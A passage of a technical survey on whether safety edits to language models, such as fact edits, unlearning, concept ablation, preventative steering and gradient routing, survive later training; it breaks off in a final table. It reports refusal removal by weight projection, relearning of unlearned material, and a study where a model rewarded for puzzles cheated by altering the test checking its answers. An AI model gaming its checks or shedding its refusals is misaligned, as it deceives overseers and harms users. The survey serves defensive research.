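Kum and colleagues did not retrain the models after removing the weights. Siam and colleagues also did no retraining in their most relevant test, in which they cut the 10% of neurons *most* specific to mathematics or code. The models lost the skill completely, while their answers to unrelated questions stayed fairly stable. Siam and colleagues report retraining results only for models that had lost the least specific neurons.

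The missing experiment would hold the deleted weights at zero, train one copy of the model on code and another on text that doesn't involve code, and do the same with the control. The theory and the smaller experiments suggest that the first copy would quickly regain at least some of its programming ability. How much it would regain, and how quickly, is unknown, because the fast recoveries seen so far followed heavy damage or occurred in small models, and the training data taught the lost skill directly.

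## What unrelated later training does to edits

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for an unrelated purpose. For example, a company might delete a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject and then train the model to answer customers' questions. According to the linear theory, this training does not pull the model towards the removed feature as long as the feature does not correlate with the model's errors on the new data. But drift can still weaken the edit, because the edit may depend on weights that the new training changes.

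### Telling drift from restoration

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about a composer's birthplace from Vienna to Lisbon, and after unrelated training the model no longer says Lisbon. The original behaviour has returned if the model now says Vienna, but the edit has only faded if it gives a different answer, such as Prague. A single answer could be a coincidence, so an experimenter should count the outcomes over many edits and several training runs.

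Vienna could also come back because the new data mention the composer, or because it is a good guess for any composer. A control model that never knew the fact, given the same training, shows how often this happens. If both models show a behaviour in 10% of their answers at the start, the comparison might turn out in these ways:

| Edited model | Model that never had the behaviour | Likely explanation |
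|---|---|---|
| Rises to 60% in every run | Rises to 60% | The training taught the behaviour |
| Rises to 60% in every run | Stays near 10% | The edit left something behind, and training brought it back |
| Ends between 0% and 30%, depending on the run | Stays near 10% | Drift |

Even the result in the middle row does not prove that training favours the old behaviour, because an edit may hide a behaviour without deleting it. If the old mechanism still adds 10 to some output and the edit adds −8, the output is 2. If training then shrinks the edit's contribution to −3, the output rises to 7, whether or not this lowers the loss. To test whether training favours the old behaviour, the experimenter can temporarily undo the edit and measure the loss on the new training data. If the loss hardly changes, training on that data puts little pressure on the network to restore the old behaviour.

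### Facts written into weights

Edits that insert a new fact make drift easy to recognise, because the experimenter knows both the old answer and the new one. Two common methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat a weight matrix *W* in an MLP layer as a lookup table. A subject such as "Windows Mobile 6.5" produces an activation *k*, the key. The matrix turns it into *Wk*, the value, from which later layers recall facts about the subject. The method first searches for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes *W* to produce it. The simplest such change is

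new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

which gives exactly *v* for the key *k* and leaves the value for any perpendicular key as it was. MEMIT finds a compromise for up to thousands of keys at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that the keys of existing knowledge hardly use.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The later training consisted mostly of commonsense questions. The table shows what percentage of 10,000 edits worked before and after this training, on a test that requires the model to produce the new answer. DoRA is a variant of LoRA, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

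| Model and method | Before | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97 | 67–68 | 89 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 63 | 20–21 | 63 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 49 | 48–49 | 14 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 90 | 24–50 | 75 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 62 | 26–27 | 22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84 | 45–46 | 24 |

Edits usually decayed, but the amount depended on the combination. In this table, full fine-tuning did the least damage to edits in GPT-J and the most in Llama 2. MEND, a method in which a second network computes the edit, lost between 17 and 19 percentage points in all eight tests of this kind.

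Cheng and colleagues also used CounterFact, a set of false facts, where an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. GPT-J kept at least 99 of 100 such edits under every kind of fine-tuning. But in GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits from 100% to 19%, the largest fall in the main results.

A score of 19% means that the old answer was again more probable than the new one in about 81% of cases. An unedited model scored 20% in a related comparison, so GPT2-XL had largely returned to ranking the old answers higher. AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 ended at about 48% after full fine-tuning, regardless of how many there were. The old and new answers were each more probable about half the time, which looks more like the edits fading than the old answers returning. Neither score shows what the models would have answered.

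Cheng and colleagues give mixed examples of models' answers after fine-tuning. One edit changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. In another example, the original answer, India, returned. They also tried to change the native language of Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The edited model still gave the original answer, Russian, but after fine-tuning on unrelated data it switched to French. They suggest that edits made together can conflict, and that fine-tuning sometimes erases the competing edit.

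Activations also suggest drift. Cheng and colleagues found that later training shifted activations almost at right angles to the edit, whereas undoing the edit should have shifted them in the opposite direction. The edited models ended up close to models with the same fine-tuning and no edits. But half of the prompts in this comparison came from the later training tasks, and in GPT-J, prompts about the edited facts alone did not clearly separate the models.

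### Why inserted facts fade

Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite AlphaEdit's changes without penalty because existing knowledge does not use those directions. This explains why nothing protects the edits, but not why training disturbs them, since gradient descent changes *W* only along the keys that the training examples produce. Training may disturb the edits partly by changing earlier layers, which changes the key that reaches *W*. Suppose an edit adds 10 units to the value for the key (1, 0). If training turns that key into (0.8, 0.6), the edit adds only 8 units, even though *W* has not changed.

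The results in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) fit this explanation. When Wen and Zhang edited the first layer of GPT-2 XL and later trained only the layers after the fortieth, the inserted facts survived as well as the model's own. When they edited layer 10 and later trained five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits were damaged most when those five were centred on layer 10. So training may also overwrite the edited matrix directly.

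Wen and Zhang's main experiment compared 50 inserted facts with 100 that the model already knew. They removed all text containing significant words from these facts from the later training data, so the data could neither confirm nor contradict them. The inserted facts generally survived less well, even though the model had given the new answers a probability above 99%. The model recalled about 80% of its original facts both after editing and after fine-tuning. Unedited models retained similar shares of their original facts after fine-tuning.

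Two editing methods were partial exceptions. Edits made with MALMEN lasted about as well as the model's own knowledge in three of four kinds of later training. Edits made with ROME, a forerunner of MEMIT, were usually among the most fragile, but they lasted best when the later training consisted of short factual statements like those in the edits.

Wen and Zhang followed one ROME edit closely. They changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on ordinary web text. These were the model's most probable next words:

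| Stage | Most probable next words |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.4 epochs | Apple 30%, Intel 18%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Microsoft never returned to the top three. On average across all 50 facts, the new answer likewise faded and related words replaced it, while the original answer remained improbable. Training preserved the general association with a technology company but not the specific company. Shrinking the edit towards zero would have moved the model back towards Microsoft. This is the clearest case of drift among the experiments on unrelated training, though it comes from a small sample and an old model.

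Neither study includes a model that never knew the original facts. This omission matters little where the original answer does not return, but it makes the return of old preferences in GPT2-XL harder to interpret.

### Steering built into the weights

An edit can also build a projection into the weights. If *d* is a unit vector and *W* is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, replacing *W* with *W* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*W*) removes the part of that output along *d*. Fel and colleagues kept their projection in place throughout training, but this edit is made only once, so later training can undo it.

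Glass and colleagues used edits of this kind to remove refusals of harmful requests from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 general questions with answers, and they estimate that 0.1% of the answers, roughly 260, were refusals. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the edited model's answers and gave harmful ones low scores. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

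| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning removed only 2%. The supervised data were partly related to the edit, because a few hundred examples rewarded refusing. Reinforcement learning also favoured refusals, but it can reward only answers the model gives, and the edited models rarely refused. Reinforcement learning also used smaller steps and fewer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

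A second edit shortened answers by amplifying a direction for brevity. The average answer fell from 108 tokens to 61, and was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit lasts when the training data do not oppose it. SOLAR fits this conclusion poorly, because its answers returned to their original length after supervised fine-tuning even though the data contained few examples that directly opposed brevity. Two of the Llama models instead gave even shorter answers than after the edit. Supervised fine-tuning may itself change answer length, but Glass and colleagues tested unedited models for this only under reinforcement learning.

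### Why the returning refusals indicate compensation

For each edited matrix, the vector *d*ᵀ*W* shows how strongly each input contributes to the direction *d*. Glass and colleagues measured the length of this vector at each stage. If it was 10 before the edit, 0 after it and 0.1 after fine-tuning, then 1% has returned. In the runs where refusals came back, the average was 1.0% and the highest was 1.9%. An earlier version, the 2026 workshop abstract *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, reported less than 2% in every condition.

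On average, the later training changed what the matrices wrote along *d* almost three times as much as what they wrote along a random direction. But in the models where the edit had removed *d* completely, the new entries hardly resembled the old ones, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 means an identical pattern. The inputs that used to signal a refusal along *d* were therefore still almost disconnected from it, yet the models refused about half of the harmful requests or more. The refusals must have depended on other changes, so the training compensated for the edit rather than reversing it.

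Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route. They could have deleted *d* again after fine-tuning. If the refusals had survived, the new route would not have needed *d*. In Qwen3 and SOLAR, the two models that lost most of the edit's effect, the original edit had weakened *d* without removing it, so later layers might have learned to respond more strongly to what remained.

The controls also don't establish how much of the refusal behaviour training restored and how much it taught anew. Unedited models refused 90% of harmful requests before supervised fine-tuning and 94% after it, which shows that the training did not disrupt refusal that was already intact. A model that had never learned to refuse would be a more useful control, because a few hundred example refusals might teach it to refuse too. SOLAR shows some sign of this, since its unedited version's refusal rate rose from 60% to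 79%.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearned material sometimes comes back after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. The model reproduced the passage after training on general descriptions of the characters.

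If a model reproduces an unlearned passage after training on new text that does not contain it, the model must have kept some of the passage, so unlearning suppressed it without deleting it. This does not explain why some texts bring material back more readily than others. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, sorted the new text by topic and found that text closely related to the unlearned material restored the most.

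Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so the models received different numbers of updates. When they gave every model the same number of updates and took its best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the meaningless filler text *lorem ipsum* restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

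The score in these tests measures how many words a model's answers share, in the same order, with the original model's answers. Unlearning can damage a model's general ability to write, and recovering that ability would raise the score even if no forgotten fact returned. A comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would be most useful here.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery to similar syntax instead. They measure the similarity of two sentences as

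1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

so "cart" and "cat" score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. On the Harry Potter questions, all three of BLUR's sets score between 0.18 and 0.19, including the filler. They take this as a reason why the three sets worked about equally well. But almost any two sentences share some letters in the same order, so scores this low say little about syntax.

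Their own experiment is more convincing. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then trained the model further in one of two ways. The similarity score was 0.23 after training on other questions about the same authors, and 0.45 after training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording as the test.

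After enough unlearning with one common method, training on questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though those questions could include the forgotten names, as in a question about where a named author was born. Training on questions in the same wording about other people restored the names within a few updates. A model could hardly guess an invented name exactly, so the names must have survived in the weights. This makes a control model that never saw the names much less necessary.

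To find out why wording mattered, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into its stock phrase ("The full name of the author is...") and the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrase more than on the name. When later training taught the model to use the phrase again, the model also recovered the name. They then had another model paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. This time the loss on phrases and names rose about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning, later training no longer restored the names.

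The later training data never required the model to produce the forgotten names, but they did require the phrase that unlearning had damaged. The linear theory allows forgotten behaviour to regrow in this way through correlated errors. The original behaviour returned here only after training on data that repaired the relevant part, which is evidence of incomplete deletion, not of a general tendency to recover everything the model used to know.

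### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, that almost any further training moves a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Alignment here means later training that makes a model safer or more helpful, with far less data than pretraining uses.

Their theorem treats a model as a compressor, since a model with low loss on a text can encode it in few bits. They suppose the model is fitted to a large dataset, a small one and a very small third one that acts as a disturbance. As the third dataset grows, the fit to each of the other two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare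 this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

The theorem assumes that the frequencies of different texts follow a Pareto distribution and that larger models capture longer stretches of text exactly. It also pools all the data, ignoring the order of training. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and a small dataset can change a model's behaviour partly because it comes last.

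Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem describes how quickly a model forgets, not what it does instead. The fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, but more slowly, so a model could lose its alignment without recovering any particular earlier behaviour. In the Windows Mobile edit, the model's own knowledge was stable and the inserted fact faded, as the theorem would suggest, but the answer from pretraining did not return.

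Ji and colleagues saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. The later versions had already passed through the earlier states, so traces of those states might make the return easier even if nothing pulls the model towards pretraining.

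They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage performed better at first, but their performance fell faster in the second stage and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the second stage directly trained the opposite behaviour, these results do not show what unrelated training would do.

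### The 2026 account of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without assuming a pull towards pretraining. They split the change in a model's alignment into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one answer does not affect similar ones, the rebound force is

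−*S* × *A* + (1 − *S*) × *B*

*S* is the probability that an answer is aligned. *A* is the probability that two aligned answers drawn from the model are identical, and *B* is the same probability for two unaligned answers.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are aligned and that its unaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so *B* is 0.1. If the aligned answers are all the same refusal, *A* is 1 and the force is −0.8 + 0.02 = −0.78. If the aligned answers are spread evenly over ten different refusals, *A* is 0.1 and the force is only −0.08 + 0.02 = −0.06. Narrow alignment training should therefore be easier to reverse.

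The formula depends only on the model's current answers, not on the training that produced them. In a mostly unaligned model the sign usually changes, so the force favours alignment. The rebound force acts alongside a driving force from the new data. If those data match the model's current answers exactly, the driving force in the first example is +0.78 and the two forces cancel. As in any gradient update, the net effect depends on the difference between the new data and the model's current answers.

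Huang and colleagues found that models they had trained to be safe became unsafe after a little training on unsafe answers, and that misaligned models recovered after a little training on good ones. Training on general instruction data with no particular connection to safety also made the safe models less safe, and this happened faster in models that had learned from narrower safety data.

The instruction data behind that last result were less neutral than they look, so the result is not clear evidence that unrelated training removes an edit-like change. Every model had trained on the same dataset just before its safety training, so returning to it could have restored the earlier state. The data also train models to follow instructions, which may conflict with refusing. In the full equation, both forces depend on how strongly training on one prompt affects answers to another, so truly unrelated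 data should weaken the rebound force along with the driving force. Huang and colleagues could not measure either force directly in models of this size, and their theory covers only limited amounts of supervised fine-tuning.

They also tested whether a model that loses its alignment returns to its original state. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until the safety score matched the original level. Their controls were models that had never had the safety training, a comparison most of the other studies lack. In one series with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.38 in the control. After safety training and a full reversal of the behaviour, it was −1.15 in the model trained for 128 steps and −1.04 in the model trained for 1,024. The 1,024-step model therefore still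 gave each token about 40% more probability, on average, than the control did. Models with longer safety training also became safe again faster when retrained on the same data.

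## Training-time interventions that remove the need to compensate

A developer may be able to avoid compensation by intervening while the model learns. Concept ablation blocks an internal route to the unwanted behaviour. Preventative steering supplies the behaviour artificially during training and stops afterwards. Gradient routing directs the learning of the behaviour into a part of the network that the developer later deletes.

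Researchers often test such methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Nadaf describes the original case, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. The methods aim to let a model learn the narrow task without the wider change. Writing insecure code isn't useful in itself, but the task makes both the narrow learning and the wider change easy to measure.

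### Blocking a concept

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, start by looking for directions that represent unwanted concepts. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, compare its activations with the original model's and extract the main directions of difference. Another is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder. A researcher reads the texts that activate each direction most and selects the directions that seem unwanted, such as those for crime, violence or secrets. The team then fine-tunes with a projection that deletes the selected directions. Afterwards they remove the projection and run the model normally.

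As in the linear theory, the projection freezes what the network writes along the blocked directions. This is useful for keeping a concept from growing, but the projection is not meant to delete a concept from the finished model.

Overall, misaligned answers fell tenfold. With directions found by comparing activations, they fell 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so the method did more than limit learning. Deleting random directions, or the largest ones without interpreting them, reduced misalignment less.

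kh4dien and colleagues also tried two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue always agreed with the correct answer during training. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar, but the stereotypical gender of a profession gave the same answer. When the team reversed the cue in testing, ordinary models sometimes scored near 0%, and concept ablation raised some of these scores to nearly 100%. It failed when the model had to answer a question about pronouns and ignore one about subject–verb agreement, or the reverse. The team found it hard to isolate directions for two such similar concepts.

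Nadaf's projection is weaker evidence that the narrow behaviour and the general harm can be separated, because it prevented both. Its effect did depend on the chosen directions, which Nadaf had found in the original model before any training on bad advice. Without a projection, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, and deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions did not change this.

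### Supplying a trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the opposite intervention. The researchers prompt a model to give answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers that do not. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a vector *v*. During fine-tuning they use

new activation = activation + *ε* × *v*

where *ε* sets the strength, and afterwards they stop adding the vector. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. A more literal explanation is that the vector already makes the change that would help the model fit the data, so the weights do not need to.

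The team tested the method on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training them on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing information. Even training on wrong answers to maths problems could cause all three. Preventative steering limited these changes with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits but made the models less capable.

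Members of the team later taught a model 1,000 recent facts, which also made it invent more information. They then chose steering strengths that returned invention to its original level. Preventative steering lowered the model's accuracy on questions about the new facts from 93% to 79%, while steering after training lowered it to 37%.

### Why adding and removing can have similar results

One reader of kh4dien and colleagues' summary pointed out that the two methods achieve similar results even though they do apparently opposite things to the same kind of vector. Fel and colleagues group both with methods that "explain away" an unwanted concept, but the two do this in different ways.

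Steering during training removes the loss that a model would otherwise reduce by learning a trait, while concept ablation leaves that loss in place and blocks the usual way of reducing it. Suppose the model's own level of the trait is 2, the training data fit best at 10, and the loss is half the squared difference. Ordinary training raises the level to 10. If steering adds the missing 8, the loss is zero, so the model's own level stays at 2, even after the steering stops. If concept ablation instead uses a projection to hold the level at 0, the loss is 50, and changing the model's own level cannot reduce it.

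Projecting out a direction can also steer the model. Ordinary helpful answers may lie on the opposite side of zero from malicious ones. If the original activation is −3 along the malicious direction, setting it to 0 has the same immediate effect as adding 3. "Persona Vectors" suggests that this is why concept ablation protected its models from malice and sycophancy.

The concept-ablation team tested this idea by separating the two effects. In one version, they shifted the activations exactly as the projection would but let the gradient pass through normally. In the other, they left the activations alone and removed only the gradient along the chosen directions. For one of their two models, the shift alone worked almost as well as the full method. For the other, the shift alone did nothing, and blocking the gradient produced most of the benefit. Concept ablation can evidently work through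 either effect, but nobody has explained what determines which one matters. One proposal is that the shift helps only when zero lies on the malicious side of the model's normal activations, which researchers could check before training.

### When steering supplies too much

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds a statement of the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every training example and omits it after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this method reduced emergent misalignment while models still learned the narrow behaviour.

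Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious answers. They adjusted the two methods to have about the same side effect on a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. Another model scored the trained model's malice from 0 to 100.

| Measurement | No protection | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Loss on malicious answers before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
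| Initial push towards malice (cosine) | +0.012 | −0.021 | +0.002 |
| Change in the model's own activation along the malicious direction | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |
| Use of capitals, when all training answers use them | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The prompts fit the simple explanation. They make the malicious answers easier to predict, so the loss falls and the push towards malice almost disappears. The steering vector reduced the loss only at low strengths, and the loss was lowest at *ε* = 0.75. Grant and colleagues used *ε* = 2 in the comparison, where the loss was higher than with no steering. Yet the protection kept improving as they increased the strength, and malice fell to 2.8 at *ε* = 9.

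In the earlier example, suppose steering supplies 12 instead of 8. The total is 14, which is too high, so training lowers the model's own level from 2 to −2. When the steering stops, the model has less of the trait than it started with. The network has compensated for the added signal, and the developer has removed the signal but kept the compensation. This explains why steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. When a model already trained on malicious answers continued on the same data, steering left its malice score 61 points lower than training without protection did, while prompts left it 0.7 points lower. (Single prompts worked somewhat better than the rotating set of three used here, but steering still reduced existing traits far more.)

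The reversed push is only part of the explanation. In shorter runs without steering, forcing the gradient to push away from malice reduced the malice score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it the other way made a model malicious even on normal data. But when Grant and colleagues deleted this part of the gradient in a steered model, malice rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so much of the protection remained. Deleting it in an unprotected model made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the concept-ablation model, in which blocking the gradient was enough. But Grant and colleagues blocked one direction for malice, while the concept-ablation team blocked directions chosen for how they changed in fine-tuning.

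Preventative steering should fail when the vector does not supply what would help the model fit the data. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. These failures also show that the model does not simply learn to be malicious whenever an unusual signal is present. Steering with a vector for inventing information reduced that trait only from 99.3 to 86.0. In a different Qwen model, the data did not initially push the model along that vector, which left steering no push to reverse, and steering again failed, although prompts did reduce the trait. Very strong steering also prevents the model from learning harmless habits, such as writing in capitals.

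### Why a blocked feature need not regrow

Concept ablation doesn't remove the training pressure to use the blocked feature, so by the rebuilding equation the feature can return in other directions. How much it returns depends partly on whether the model can fit the data without it. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious, and it can choose pronouns by grammar alone. Once it has learned such a solution, bringing back the blocked concept would reduce the loss very little. Penalizing reliance on a feature worked for the bird classifiers for the same reason.

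The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they learned to write insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. In 71% of cases, stopping early avoided misalignment completely and kept at least 90% of the skill. So even without a projection, models seem able to learn most of the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, if training stops early enough.

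In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for moving 20 internal features at one layer towards misalignment, rather than deleting directions. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty had reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, but misalignment gradually returned with further passes.

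Misalignment also came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after the penalised one, so its return did not require those layers to adapt. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment. A new search at that layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. The network had come to use other directions at or before the blocked layer, as the theory predicts. Because a penalty differs from a projection, the experiment does not show how long the effect of concept ablation would last, but it suggests that a result after one pass may not be permanent.

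Concept ablation should therefore fail if the selected directions miss part of the concept, if training runs long enough for the model to rebuild it, or if the task cannot be learned without it. In the last case, the model must either rebuild the concept or fail to learn the task. Nadaf's model failed to learn, perhaps because giving reckless advice depends heavily on the persona that the projections deleted. The projections acted at three layers, which may also have made rebuilding harder. Even with a perfect projection, the model can learn some other bad solution that nobody thought to block.

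### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing allows the network to learn the unwanted behaviour but controls where. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the error signal by a mask as it travels backwards through the network. For an activation *a* and a mask *m*, they use

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × copy of *a*

where the copy has the same value but passes back no gradient. The sum is always *a*, so the forward pass does not change. With *m* = 1 the weights behind *a* learn normally, and with *m* = 0 they receive no signal through it.

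Cloud and colleagues remove a network's knowledge of a subject by adding extra neurons to the network and training it from scratch. On text about that subject, they update the extra neurons normally but reduce or block updates to the original neurons in the same layers. Then they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the network on other text to repair general damage.

The extra neurons also learn from relevant unlabelled examples. Suppose the main network contributes 2 to an output that should be 10, and labelled examples have taught the extra neurons to contribute the other 8. When an unlabelled example arrives, the output is already 10 and the main network has no error to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It resembles preventative steering, except that a trained part of the network supplies the behaviour instead of a fixed vector. They did not see absorption in a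 comparison method that switches on only one module at a time. With the extra neurons off, the main network in the example would have an error of 8 and would learn the subject itself.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge still escapes confinement. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its Spanish to certain parameters, but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters meant to hold it, the model kept as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 144 million unlabelled tokens. The proportion was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

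Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to an already trained 8-billion-parameter model in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model was rewarded for solving arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by changing the test that checked its answers. A monitor detected only one way of cheating. When the team penalised that method, the model switched to another, which it used in about 26% of attempts. Under gradient routing, training on the detected attempts changed only a set of added neurons. With these neurons in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but cheating fell almost to zero after the team deleted them. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

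Ward and colleagues think their method works partly like inoculation, since the added neurons already make cheating likely and leave less for the other neurons to learn. Training also put little pressure on the full model to develop new ways to cheat, because the detected one already earned the reward. Their evidence for absorption in these models is weak.

Gradient routing should fail when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with useful ones. Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of viruses to a chosen region of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that region raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94) than on virology text (1.69), and the model needed further training to recover. Routing can also fail if undetected examples differ too much from the detected ones for the deletable part to learn both. In reinforcement learning, if the model always cheats, the remaining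 parts have no honest attempts to learn from.

### Whether the effects survive later training

Experiments on concept ablation and preventative steering have mostly tested models at the end of protected training. Neither method makes a model incapable of the unwanted behaviour. Nadaf added the persona subspace to the activations of a model that had never trained on bad advice, and the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If a protected model later trained on similar bad data without protection, it would probably learn the behaviour much as the original model would.

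A model that scores low on a trait at the end of training may also still show it in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They still gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including harmless ones unlike the training prompt. Steering may have a related weakness. Grant and colleagues found that most of the malice remaining after steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt, so the trait partly depended on the training context.

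Shilov and colleagues tested gradient routing more directly by retraining a model on the subject they had deleted. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. After RMU, a method that unlearns a subject after training, relearning took only 50 steps. Deletion with gradient routing therefore left few traces that could speed up relearning. Routing also slowed the original training by about 6%.

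The advantage was less clear in Cloud and colleagues' earlier test with children's stories about forests and trees. With complete labels, routing withstood retraining on 64 such stories no better than RMU did once they corrected for general damage, although combining the two worked better than either alone. When many stories were unlabelled, routing outperformed filtering the data.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. After a module was deleted, the model resisted relearning that subject about as well as models trained on data with the subject filtered out. Each relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and the team expects more training to restore some of the ability even in the models trained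 on filtered data. They do not know whether later instruction tuning or training on human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

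## What each mechanism predicts for durable safety edits

A safety edit is an edit meant to make a model less likely to cause harm. Some are meant to remove a capability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Others are meant to change a disposition, so that the model refuses harmful requests it could answer. A model that has lost a capability must relearn the missing content before anyone can misuse it, whereas further training only has to change how a refusing model responds, because that model still has the content.

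An edit's durability depends on what people do with the model afterwards. If nobody trains the model again, the edit has to withstand only redundancy and self-repair. Routine fine-tuning adds any pressure the new task creates to restore the removed behaviour. Deliberate tampering is harder to withstand because the tamperer can create a high training demand for that behaviour by choosing data that reward it. Developers who let anyone download a model's weights cannot prevent such tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering require a lot of both.

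### Four predictions

Each biological mechanism suggests a different way an edit can fail. Parts with overlapping functions can compensate for one another, buffering can mask a disturbance up to some threshold, the response can depend on the form of the damage, and further selection or training can restore whatever it still rewards.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a safety edit | Observation that would refute it |
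|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy | The behaviour survives unless the edit removes every route to it together | Deleting one of several working routes removes the behaviour as completely as deleting them all |
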